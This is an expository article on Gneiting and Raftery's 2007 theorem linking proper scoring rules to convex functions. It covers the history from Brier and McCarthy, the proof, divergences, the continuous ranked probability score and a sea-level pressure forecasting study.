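# Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 theorem on proper scoring rules and convex functions

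## Scoring rules and what was known before 2007

Gneiting and Raftery's theorem in mathematical statistics is about scoring rules, which are formulas that set a forecaster's reward from the probabilities she stated and the outcome that occurred. The theorem shows that a forecaster can expect the highest reward for stating her true beliefs exactly when the scoring rule comes from a convex function (one with a bowl-shaped graph) and the lines or planes that touch its graph from below. It holds for outcomes of any kind, from rain or no rain to tomorrow's temperature, and allows infinite penalties.

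Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published the theorem in 2007 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The theorem and its proof had already appeared in a University of Washington technical report (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) with the same title as the article, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Parts of the result were by then half a century old.

### Rewards and honest reports

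Suppose that one of m outcomes will occur. A forecast p is a list of m probabilities that add up to 1, and a scoring rule S assigns a number S(p, i) to each forecast p and outcome i. This number is the forecaster's reward, so higher is better. Under one simple rule, the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurs. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't.

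She has to report before she knows the outcome, so she can only weigh averages. If she believes the probabilities q and reports p, her expected score is

S(p; q) = q₁S(p, 1) + q₂S(p, 2) + … + qₘS(p, m).

A scoring rule is proper if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every belief q and every report p, so the true belief is always a best report. It is strictly proper if the true belief is the only best report. Both definitions assume that the forecaster cares only about her average reward.

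A rule that pays the forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs is not proper. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports that rain is certain, it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. In general, a report of p has an expected payment of 0.3 + 0.4p, so she does best to report 1. A forecaster who believes 0.51 has a weaker incentive to exaggerate, but she should also report 1. Anyone who reads these forecasts therefore can't distinguish a near coin-flip from a near certainty.

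The Brier score removes the incentive to misreport. The version that Gneiting and Raftery use is minus the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores −(0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.18 if it rains and −(0.7² + 0.7²) = −0.98 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it therefore expects a score of 0.7 × (−0.18) + 0.3 × (−0.98) = −0.42. Reporting that rain is certain would score 0 on a wet day and −2 on a dry one, for an average of −0.60. In general, the expected score of a report p is −0.42 − 2(p − 0.7)², which is largest only at p = 0.7.

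Conventions for the Brier score differ. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the two-outcome score as a single squared error and treat it as a penalty, so lower is better. Under their convention, the same two reports would score 0.21 and 0.30. These differences don't affect whether the rule is proper, because a proper rule stays proper when all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by an amount that does not depend on the report. For example, a client can add 2 to every Brier reward so that she never has to fine her forecaster.

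Some rules are proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score gives a reward of 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.7, her expected reward is 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.6 or 0.95. She gains nothing by lying, but the client learns only whether her belief is above or below one half. A constant reward is proper in the same weak sense.

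### Convex functions and subgradients

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and strictly convex if the graph lies below that line everywhere between them. The relevant function for scoring rules is the expected score of an honest forecaster, G(q) = S(q; q). For the Brier score with two outcomes, G(q) = −2q(1 − q), where q now stands for the probability of rain alone. This function is strictly convex, and it falls from 0 at both ends, where the forecaster is certain, to −0.5 in the middle. For the zero-one score, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q. Its graph is a V, which is convex but not strictly convex, because it is a straight line between 0.6 and 0.9.

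A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches a convex function at a given point and never rises above it. Where the graph is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary slope. At the bottom of the V, at q = 0.5, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. With more than two outcomes, the line becomes a plane and the subgradient becomes a list of numbers, one for each outcome.

On the Brier curve, the slope at q = 1 is 2, and the tangent line there has the equation 2(q − 1). At q = 0.7 this line has height −0.60, which is the score the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expected from reporting certainty. The curve itself has height −0.42 there, the expected score of an honest report. The line's height matches the expected score for a general reason, which mathematicians began to describe in the 1950s.

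### Brier and Good: two rules that work

The practical problem came from meteorology. According to Border's California Institute of Technology course notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. E. B. Garriott objected from the United States that the public wanted its forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms".

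Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how grading forecasts went wrong at the U.S. Weather Bureau. A forecaster could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to analyze the weather. As a remedy, Brier proposed the quadratic score, a penalty between 0 and 2 averaged over many occasions. Reversing its sign gives the Brier score used above.

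Brier illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, which received a penalty of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and gave rain the same probability every time would have done best with 0.3, for a penalty of 0.42. Using a long-run climate figure of 0.2 instead would have given a penalty of 0.44. In general, the best constant forecast matches the observed frequencies.

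This falls a little short of propriety, because Brier's statement concerns frequencies counted after the events, while propriety concerns what a forecaster believes beforehand about a single event. He asserted the rest without proof, warning that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Waghmare and Ziegel write that Brier showed the quadratic score to reward the forecaster's most accurate probability, whereas Border finds the argument hard to follow. The missing step is only to replace the observed frequencies with the forecaster's beliefs, after which the same algebra proves that the score is strictly proper.

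The statistician I. J. Good supplied a second rule, with a proof, in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society on September 22, 1951. The lecture was published in 1952 and reprinted in a collection of landmark papers as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. Good's rule is the logarithmic score, S(p, i) = log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a score of about −0.61 if she reports 0.7 and about −0.76 if she reports 0.9. If she reports 1, her expected score is minus infinity, because her score on a dry day would be the logarithm of zero.

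When there are three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score, unlike the quadratic score, depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and not on how the rest was divided among the others. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property; Border sets the proof as an exercise. But the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an outcome assigned zero probability occurs, and this caused difficulties in the general theory for decades.

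### McCarthy's claim and its proof

Brier and Good had each produced one rule, but neither had a method for finding others or for telling by inspection whether a rule was proper. John McCarthy, who later designed the programming language Lisp, offered such a method in 1956 in "Measures of the value of information", a two-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. McCarthy (1981) explained in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that he had imagined paying a weatherman for advice. He first wanted a payment that would lead the weatherman to state his actual probabilities, and then one that would also make him carry out the experiments the client would have chosen, given what they cost him. McCarthy's answer was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

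The first task led him to convex functions. In Border's modern wording, which follows McCarthy "more or less", a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its rewards S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) form a subgradient, at p, of a function f that is homogeneous and strictly convex over the probability lists. Homogeneous means that f is defined for all lists of nonnegative numbers, including those that do not add up to 1, and that doubling every number in a list doubles f.

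The second property, homogeneity, matters because there are too many subgradients on the probability lists alone. Adding the same bonus to every entry of a subgradient at p gives another subgradient, since the entries of p and of any other forecast q both add up to 1 and the bonus cancels. But the new subgradient may work badly as a payment scheme, because a bonus that changes with the report, such as an extra dollar for anyone who says 0.9, would draw forecasters away from their beliefs. Homogeneity excludes such bonuses by forcing the average reward of an honest forecaster to equal f(p).

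McCarthy gave no proof. The mathematician Andrew Gleason also pointed out an error that affected the case of two possible kinds of weather. McCarthy told Shubik that he had lost interest by then "and never understood exactly what was at issue".

Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler gave a full proof in their 1971 paper "Proper scores for probability forecasters". They kept McCarthy's homogeneous functions but did not require a finite list of outcomes. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, they extended the result to distributions on the real line that have a density, a curve for which the area under it over an interval is the probability of that interval. The extension covered forecasts of temperatures and prices but not, for example, the usual forecast of rainfall, which gives a positive probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive amounts.

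### Savage, Schervish and the trouble with infinity

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, published his own account in the same year, in "Elicitation of personal probabilities and expectations". He worked with a finite number of outcomes and described proper rules directly through a convex function and its tangents. He also examined rules under which reporting 0.9 while believing 0.7 lowers the expected score as much as reporting 0.7 while believing 0.9. He found that, for two outcomes, such a symmetric loss must depend on the squared difference between report and belief, as it does under the Brier score.

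Savage called his own general formula "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery took that as an admission that it still needed a rigorous version. The difficulty arises when a forecaster may give an outcome zero probability. Savage's result, in the form that requires every reward to be finite, then excludes the logarithmic score. For two outcomes, the expected score function of the logarithmic score is q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q). Its graph becomes vertical at q = 0 and q = 1, so it has no finite slope at those points and therefore no ordinary subgradient from which to build the rewards.

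Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, show what the combined work of McCarthy and Savage establishes for finitely many outcomes: every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex expected score function, and conversely, every strictly convex function with bounded slope is the expected score function of a strictly proper rule. If the slope is unbounded, the function still gives a strictly proper rule, but only for forecasts that assign every outcome a positive probability. The logarithmic score is an example. This restriction is awkward in practice because forecasters sometimes want to give an outcome zero probability.

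The theory was more developed for yes-or-no events. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of the tangent formula for them in 1966. In 1989 Mark Schervish connected the proper rules for such events to simple decisions, such as whether to pay for protection against rain, by writing each rule as a weighted sum over the possible ratios of cost to loss. He suggested that his theorem generalized Savage's. Gneiting and Raftery accept this for Savage's figurative formula, but they point out that the rigorous version of that formula covers more rules than Schervish's theorem, which has extra continuity conditions.

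Before the technical report that Gneiting and Raftery issued in 2005, no statement that was both simple and rigorous covered general outcome spaces and infinite penalties together. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, credits McCarthy, Savage and Schervish with the link between proper rules and convex functions, and dates the extension to scores of minus infinity to work from 2007 onwards. Hendrickson and Buehler had gone furthest towards general outcomes, but they used a function defined on a larger space than the set of forecasts. Practice was ahead of theory, because James Matheson and Robert Winkler had introduced a score in 1976 for forecasts of any real-valued quantity, whether or not the forecast had a density.

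## The 2007 theorem, its proof and the divergences it yields

Gneiting and Raftery's theorem applies to regular scoring rules, which can give infinite penalties only in certain cases. A regular rule is proper exactly when its scores for each report come from a subgradient of a convex function at that report, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex.

For finitely many outcomes, the rewards have the form

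S(p, i) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′ᵢ(p).

Here G is a convex function of the probability list and G′(p) is a subgradient of G at p. G′ᵢ(p) is the subgradient's entry for outcome i, and G′(p)·p is the sum of all its entries, each multiplied by the matching probability in p. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, averaging this formula over her belief gives

S(p; q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p),

which is the height above q of the tangent drawn at p. If she is honest, q equals p, the last term vanishes and she expects G(p). The reward S(p, i) is the height of the same tangent at the corner where outcome i is certain.

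The subtracted term G′(p)·p cancels any constant added to every entry of the subgradient. It therefore replaces McCarthy's requirement that G be homogeneous, and G needs to be defined only on probability vectors.

For general outcomes, the forecast is a probability distribution P, and integrals replace the sums:

S(P, ω) = G(P) − ∫ G\*(P, ω′) dP(ω′) + G\*(P, ω).

The outcome ω may be a temperature, a wind direction or a whole weather map. The forecasts must form a convex class, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The function G\*(P, ·) is a subtangent of G at P. It assigns a number, possibly infinite, to each outcome. Its average under P must be finite, its average under every other permitted Q must be well defined, and it must satisfy the tangent inequality

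G(Q) ≥ G(P) + ∫ G\*(P, ω) dQ(ω) − ∫ G\*(P, ω) dP(ω).

Gneiting and Raftery describe this version as more general and considerably simpler than those of McCarthy and of Hendrickson and Buehler.

### Where infinite penalties may occur

A scoring rule is regular if the expected score is always finite for an honest report and either finite or minus infinity for a dishonest one. With finitely many outcomes, this means that every score S(p, i) is finite, except that it may be minus infinity if the report p gave outcome i zero probability.

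The logarithmic score meets the condition. A forecaster who honestly reports no chance of snow believes that snow has zero probability, so the convention that zero times infinity is zero removes the infinite penalty from her expected score. Her expected score is minus infinity only if she reports zero while believing that snow has a positive probability.

Waggoner explains that rewards of plus infinity would cause two problems. An average containing both plus and minus infinity would be undefined. Even without minus infinity, a report that earned an infinite reward when it snowed would be a best report for anyone who thought snow was possible, whatever else they believed.

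The regularity condition excludes few scoring rules of interest. In a draft from September 2004, Gneiting and Raftery noted that a proper rule for two outcomes that is not regular attaches an infinite reward or penalty to every report strictly between 0 and 1. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) restates the theorem without the condition, for scores that take only real values.

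### The proof

One direction follows directly from the tangents. Suppose that a rule has the stated form. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects the height at q of the tangent drawn at p. If she reports q instead, she expects G(q). The tangent never rises above G, so

S(p; q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p) ≤ G(q) = S(q; q),

and the rule is proper.

The proof of the other direction starts with any regular proper rule S and defines G(q) = S(q; q). For a fixed report p, the rewards S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) are fixed numbers, so the expected score S(p; q) is linear in the belief q. With two outcomes, its graph is a line from the reward on a dry day, at q = 0, to the reward on a wet day, at q = 1. Each report has its own line. Since honesty is always a best report, G(q) is the height of the highest line at q, so G is the upper envelope of the lines.

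An upper envelope of straight lines is convex. To check this, take two beliefs q₀ and q₁ and a mixture q = (1 − λ)q₀ + λq₁, with λ between 0 and 1. Because the expected score is linear in the belief,

G(q) = S(q; q) = (1 − λ)S(q; q₀) + λS(q; q₁) ≤ (1 − λ)G(q₀) + λG(q₁).

The inequality holds because a forecaster who believes q₀ or q₁ cannot gain by reporting the mixture q. It means that G at q is no higher than the straight line joining its values at q₀ and q₁, so G is convex by definition.

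We can now recover the formula for the rewards. The line for report p touches G at p, where it gives the honest expected score, and lies on or below G everywhere else. It is therefore a tangent, and the list of rewards S(p, 1), …, S(p, m) is a subgradient at p. With G′ᵢ(p) = S(p, i), the first two terms of the formula cancel, because G(p) and G′(p)·p both equal the honest expected score, and only S(p, i) is left. The same argument works for general outcomes with integrals in place of sums. The cancellation requires regularity, because G(P) could not be subtracted from itself if it were infinite.

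The strict version depends on whether ties can occur. If a forecaster with belief q does equally well by reporting some other p, the tangent to G at p also touches G at q. Between these points, G lies on or above the tangent and, because it is convex, on or below the straight line that joins them. That line is part of the tangent, so G is straight between p and q and is not strictly convex.

Conversely, suppose G is straight between p and q, and let m be the belief halfway between them. The average of S(m; p) and S(m; q) is G(m), which is also the average of G(p) and G(q). Since S(m; p) cannot exceed G(p) and S(m; q) cannot exceed G(q), each must equal its upper limit. A forecaster who believes p therefore expects the same score from reporting m as from reporting p. So ties between reports occur exactly when G has a straight stretch. Gneiting and Raftery adapted this part of the proof from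 Hendrickson and Buehler.

### Building rules for two outcomes

With two outcomes, let p stand for the probability of rain alone, and write 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The formula becomes

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

For the Brier score, G(p) = −2p(1 − p), with slope G′(p) = 4p − 2. Substitution gives S(p, 1) = −2(1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = −2p².

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes how to read the same rewards off a graph. The tangent to the curve at the reported probability meets the graph's two edges at the two possible rewards. At p = 0.7, the Brier curve has height −0.42 and slope 0.8, so its tangent meets the right edge at −0.18, the score for a forecast of 0.7 on a wet day, and the left edge at −0.98, the score on a dry day.

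If the forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.5, she scores −0.50 whatever the weather turns out to be, because the curve is lowest at 0.5 and its tangent there is horizontal. An honest report would have given her an expected score of −0.42. She therefore expects to lose 0.08 by misreporting, which is the gap between the curve and the tangent at 0.7.

As the stated probability of rain rises, the tangent's slope never decreases, so its right end never falls and its left end never rises. Under any regular proper rule, a higher stated probability therefore never lowers the reward on a wet day and never raises it on a dry day.

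The formula also produces new scoring rules. The Brier and logarithmic scores treat all outcomes alike, and Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler's argument that such symmetry does not always reward skill appropriately. An asymmetric convex function gives an asymmetric rule. For example, G(p) = p³ gives a score of 3p² − 2p³ on a wet day and −2p³ on a dry one. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects a score of 2.1p² − 2p³ from reporting p, which is largest at p = 0.7.

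### Divergences

The expected loss from misreporting is the divergence, d(p, q) = G(q) − S(p; q). Substituting the height of the tangent for S(p; q) gives

d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)·(q − p).

For a smooth G and finitely many outcomes, this is the Bregman divergence, which Lev Bregman introduced in 1967 in work on convex optimization. Here the first argument is the report, where the tangent is drawn, and the second is the belief. Many texts on Bregman divergences write the two arguments in the opposite order.

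The order of the arguments matters because most divergences are not symmetric. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 but reports 1 has an infinite expected loss, while one who believes the probability is 1 but reports 0.7 has an expected loss of about 0.36.

The table compares four scores. The last two columns give the expected loss of a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.5 or 0.9. The scores have different scales, so losses are comparable only within a row. The spherical score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, divided by the length of the forecast vector, ‖p‖ = √(p₁² + … + pₘ²). If several outcomes tie as most likely, the zero-one reward is divided equally among them here.

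| Score | G(p) | d(p, q) | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Σ pⱼ² − 1 | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Logarithmic | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ) | 0.082 | 0.154 |
| Spherical | ‖p‖ | ‖q‖ − q·p/‖p‖ | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Zero-one | largest pⱼ | largest qⱼ minus the average qⱼ over the outcomes most likely under p | 0.200 | 0 |

The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. The logarithmic score penalizes overstating the probability as 0.9 almost twice as heavily as understating it as 0.5, while the spherical score penalizes the overstatement less than the understatement. Two strictly proper rules may therefore rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, although these differences do not affect an honest forecaster who knows her own belief.

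For the logarithmic score, G is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so a more uncertain forecaster expects a lower score even if she is honest. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is one of the f-divergences, a large family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

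The 2005 report prints the general spherical divergence with p and q swapped in its second term. In the case shown in the table, a forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 1 would then have a loss of about −0.11, which is impossible under a proper rule.

The zero-one score is not strictly proper because the sides of its V-shaped G are straight. G also has a kink at 0.5, so Gneiting and Raftery do not call the score's divergence a Bregman divergence. The score is closely related to the improper rule that gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurs. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for two outcomes, a rule equivalent to this improper one becomes the zero-one score if each stated belief is replaced by the report with the best expected score under that belief.

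### Schervish's weighting of decisions

Schervish's weighted sum for yes-or-no events can be illustrated with many clients, each of whom can pay a cost c for protection against rain or go without and lose 1 if it rains. Given a forecast probability p of rain, clients with c below p should buy protection and the others should not. If it rains, each client without protection loses 1 instead of c, which is 1 − c more than necessary. If it stays dry, each client who bought protection has wasted c.

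In Schervish's form, the score subtracts these avoidable expenses from the reward for a correct and certain forecast, with a weight w(c) on each threshold:

S(p, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)w(c) dc,

S(p, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc.

If G has a second derivative G″, differentiating the two-outcome formulas shows that S(p, 1) rises at the rate (1 − p)G″(p) and S(p, 0) falls at the rate pG″(p). Integrating these rates gives Schervish's form with the weight w = G″. For the Brier score, the weight is 4 at every threshold, and the integrals are −2(1 − p)² and −2p². *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists a weight of 2 because it uses a single squared error instead of the sum over both outcomes.

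If the forecaster believes 0.7 but reports 0.5, the loss of 0.08 comes entirely from clients with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, because only they act differently than they would on a report of 0.7. A client with c = 0.6, for instance, goes without protection and loses 0.7 on average instead of 0.6. Integrating 0.7 − c over this range, with a weight of 4, gives 0.08.

For the logarithmic score the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). It equals the Brier weight of 4 at c = 0.5 but reaches about 101 at c = 0.99, and its total is infinite, which is why the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence heavily. The spherical weight falls from about 2.8 at c = 0.5 to 1 at c = 0 and c = 1. The zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, so it does not penalize an error that leaves the forecast on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability. Strict propriety requires some weight on every interval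 of thresholds.

According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Schervish's result gave one of the first meaningful interpretations of the units in which scores measure miscalibration, the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. David Hand later independently developed similar mixtures of decision costs.

The 2005 report has two sign errors here, giving the Brier function as 2p(1 − p) and the weight as −G″. The errors cancel for the Brier score, but −G″ would make the weights for the logarithmic score negative. The 2004 draft has the correct function, −2p(1 − p). The 2005 signs would suit a convention in which scores are penalties. Under that convention, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is concave, and *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) gives the weight as minus its second derivative.

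Schervish's theorem, as Gneiting and Raftery state it, also requires the rewards to be continuous from the left, meaning that the reward at each p must equal the limit of the rewards as the report rises to p. The rewards must also not jump at p = 0. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls such technical conditions immaterial in practice, but they do exclude the zero-one score that splits its reward at a tie. On a wet day, this score gives 0 for reports below 0.5, one half at 0.5 and 1 above. The tangent formula covers it, with a horizontal tangent at the bottom of the V.

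Pruss (2026), in *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules*, gives an integral formula that needs neither continuity nor derivatives. Schervish had also extended his representation to all proper rules, but only through a countable sum of integrals. Pruss's formula obtains the dry-day reward from the wet-day reward. For p < 1,

S(p, 0) = C − pS(p, 1)/(1 − p) + ∫ S(u, 1)/(1 − u)² du,

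where the integral runs from 1/2 to p and C is any constant. At p = 1, the dry-day reward is the limit of this expression, less an optional extra penalty, if the wet-day reward is continuous there. Otherwise it is minus infinity.

For the Brier wet-day reward −2(1 − p)² and C = −1, the formula gives the dry-day reward −2p². The tie-splitting zero-one score also fits the formula, with C = 1. A client can choose any finite wet-day rewards that never fall as the stated probability of rain rises, and the formula gives dry-day rewards that make the rule proper.

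## Forecasts of continuous quantities and the weather test

The theorem covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature and rainfall, but it does not determine which convex function to use for them. One option is to adapt the familiar scores by using a probability density p in place of probabilities. If x is the observed value, the logarithmic score becomes log p(x), the quadratic score becomes 2p(x) − ∫ p(y)² dy, and the spherical score becomes p(x) divided by the square root of ∫ p(y)² dy. All three are strictly proper among forecasts with suitable densities, but Gneiting and Raftery saw two drawbacks in them.

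Density scores give no credit for near misses. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 19 and 20 degrees, another spreads hers evenly between 5 and 6, and the temperature turns out to be 20.5. Both gave the observed value a density of zero, so both get minus infinity under the logarithmic score and −1 under the quadratic score. The statistician José Bernardo defended this in 1979, arguing that only the probability a scientist assigns to a small interval around the true value should count. Atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that take into account how close the forecast was to the observed value.

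Densities also fit poorly when a forecast puts a lump of probability on one value, as rainfall forecasts do at zero. Forecasters can exploit the logarithmic score when they state densities but the data can take only certain values. A forecaster can then put 1% of her probability on a spike of width w around each possible value. The density there is 0.01/w, so narrowing the spikes raises her score without limit. This problem came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

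### The continuous ranked probability score

Matheson and Winkler's 1976 score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), avoids both problems because it uses cumulative probabilities. Let F(y) be the stated probability that the quantity will be at most y. Each threshold y poses a yes-or-no question, and F(y) is the forecaster's answer to it. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these answers:

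CRPS(F, x) = −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The squared error at each threshold is half the two-outcome Brier penalty used earlier. Weather services usually drop the minus sign and treat the CRPS as a penalty, so lower is better.

The score is proper because each of its parts is. If the forecaster's true belief is Q, her expected squared error at threshold y is (F(y) − Q(y))² + Q(y)(1 − Q(y)). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero if she reports Q(y). Adding up over all thresholds gives

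G(Q) = −∫ Q(y)(1 − Q(y)) dy and d(F, Q) = ∫ (F(y) − Q(y))² dy.

Two different distributions have different cumulative probabilities throughout some interval of thresholds, so the divergence between them is positive. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. If the mean of Q is not finite, G(Q) is minus infinity, and every report has an expected score of minus infinity.

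Gneiting and Raftery also use a second form of the score, which is often easier to compute:

CRPS(F, x) = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − x|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separates them. Take a threshold y below the outcome. It separates a draw from the outcome with probability F(y), and it separates two draws with probability 2F(y)(1 − F(y)). Subtracting half of the second probability from the first leaves F(y)², the squared error at that threshold. The same calculation above the outcome leaves (1 − F(y))².

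In this form, the penalty is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. For a forecast of a single value, the penalty is the absolute error, so the CRPS can compare probabilistic forecasts with single-value ones in the units of the observation. In the temperature example, the penalties are about 0.83 degrees for the near miss and 14.83 degrees for the other forecast.

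### Ensembles and the fair correction

Weather centers usually issue an ensemble, a set of M simulated outcomes, instead of a formula for F. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 1 and 3, and the outcome is 2. Each member misses by 1, so E|X − x| = 1. The four possible pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, differ by 0, 2, 2 and 0. Subtracting half the average difference, 0.5, from 1 leaves a penalty of 0.5.

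This calculation treats the ensemble as the complete forecast. If the members are only a sample from a wider distribution, the zeros from the self-pairs make that distribution look too narrow. On average they raise the penalty by ½E|X − X′|/M, which favors ensembles with too little spread. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the "fair" correction, which divides the sum of the differences by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². In the example, the sum is 4 and the divisor falls from 8 to 4, so the amount subtracted from the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1 and the penalty becomes 0.

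An imperfect forecast can have a fair penalty of 0. With two members, the penalty is 0 whenever the outcome lies between them, so a forecaster who could place the members by hand would choose −100 and 100. The fair score is therefore suitable only if the members are independent draws. Two independent draws from an overly wide distribution often land far from the outcome on the same side, which the score penalizes.

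### Energy, kernel and interval scores

The second form of the CRPS extends easily to vectors, such as the temperatures in several cities. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score replaces the absolute difference with the ordinary distance between vectors, raised to a power β:

ES(P, x) = ½E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖X − x‖^β.

For β between 0 and 2, the energy score is strictly proper among distributions for which E‖X‖^β is finite. In one dimension with β = 1, it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

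The score is not strictly proper at β = 2. The average squared distance from a draw from the forecast to the outcome is the forecast's variance plus the squared distance from its mean to the outcome. Half the average squared distance between two draws is also the variance. The variances cancel, so the score is minus the squared error of the mean. A forecaster therefore scores just as well by reporting the mean of her belief with no uncertainty as by reporting her whole belief.

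Kernel scores extend the construction to outcomes that need not be numbers by replacing the distance with a function g(x, x′) of two outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery require g to be nonnegative, continuous and negative definite, which means that it is symmetric and that Σ aᵢaⱼg(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never positive when the weights aᵢ add up to 0. Propriety requires this condition because the expected loss from reporting P when one believes Q is minus one half of such a sum, with the differences between P and Q as the weights, so the condition keeps the loss from being negative.

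The Brier score is a kernel score in which g is 2 for different outcomes and 0 for equal ones. For a 0.7 forecast of rain on a wet day, the formula gives 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18, as before. If g is instead the angle between two directions, the formula gives a score for wind direction, under which 359 degrees is close to 1 degree.

Sometimes a forecaster states only an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The interval score is a penalty equal to the width u − l, plus 2/α times the outcome's distance outside the interval. For a 90% interval from 10 to 20 and an outcome of 21, the penalty is 10 + 20 × 1 = 30. Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a process whose uncertainty changes over time, comparing three kinds of 95% interval. All three contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrowest kind, with an average width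 of 3.79, shrank to a point when uncertainty was highest, and it had an average penalty of 10.64. Intervals taken from the true distribution at each step were slightly wider, at 4.00 on average, but had a lower average penalty of 9.55.

### The pressure study

To show what an improper score can do in practice, Gneiting and Raftery examined 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America, made between January and June 2000. They had 16,015 records, each with an observation and five forecasts from the University of Washington's ensemble. The ensemble was overconfident: the typical error of its mean was 3.30 millibars, about 1.55 times the typical spread of its members, which was 2.13 millibars.

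Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centered on the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the five members. They then looked for the r between 0 and 5 that gave the best average score. Under a sensible score, this r should be above 1, to correct the ensembles' overconfidence.

| Score | Proper? | Best r |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical | Yes | 1.84 |
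| Quadratic | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear | No | 0.05 |
| Probability | No | 0.02 |

The linear score is p(x), the continuous counterpart of scoring a forecaster by the probability she gave to what occurred. The probability score is the probability the forecast gave to the range within 1 millibar of the observation, and meteorologists had used it to assess real ensembles. Both scores were highest for forecasts with almost no uncertainty. At r = 0.05, a typical standard deviation would be about 0.1 millibars, although the typical error was over 3 millibars.

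These scores reward a forecaster for concentrating probability on the most likely values. For example, a forecaster who believes the outcome is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 expects a linear score of 0.28 from reporting honestly, but 0.40 from claiming that the outcome is sure to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

All four proper scores showed that the forecasts were overconfident, but they gave different estimates of how much. If one value of r had made every forecast correct, all four scores would have been best at that value, given enough data. No such value existed, because the 50% intervals contained the observation half the time at r = 1.78, while the 90% intervals needed r = 2.11 to reach their stated coverage. Every value of r therefore gave imperfect forecasts, and the scores penalize the same imperfection differently.

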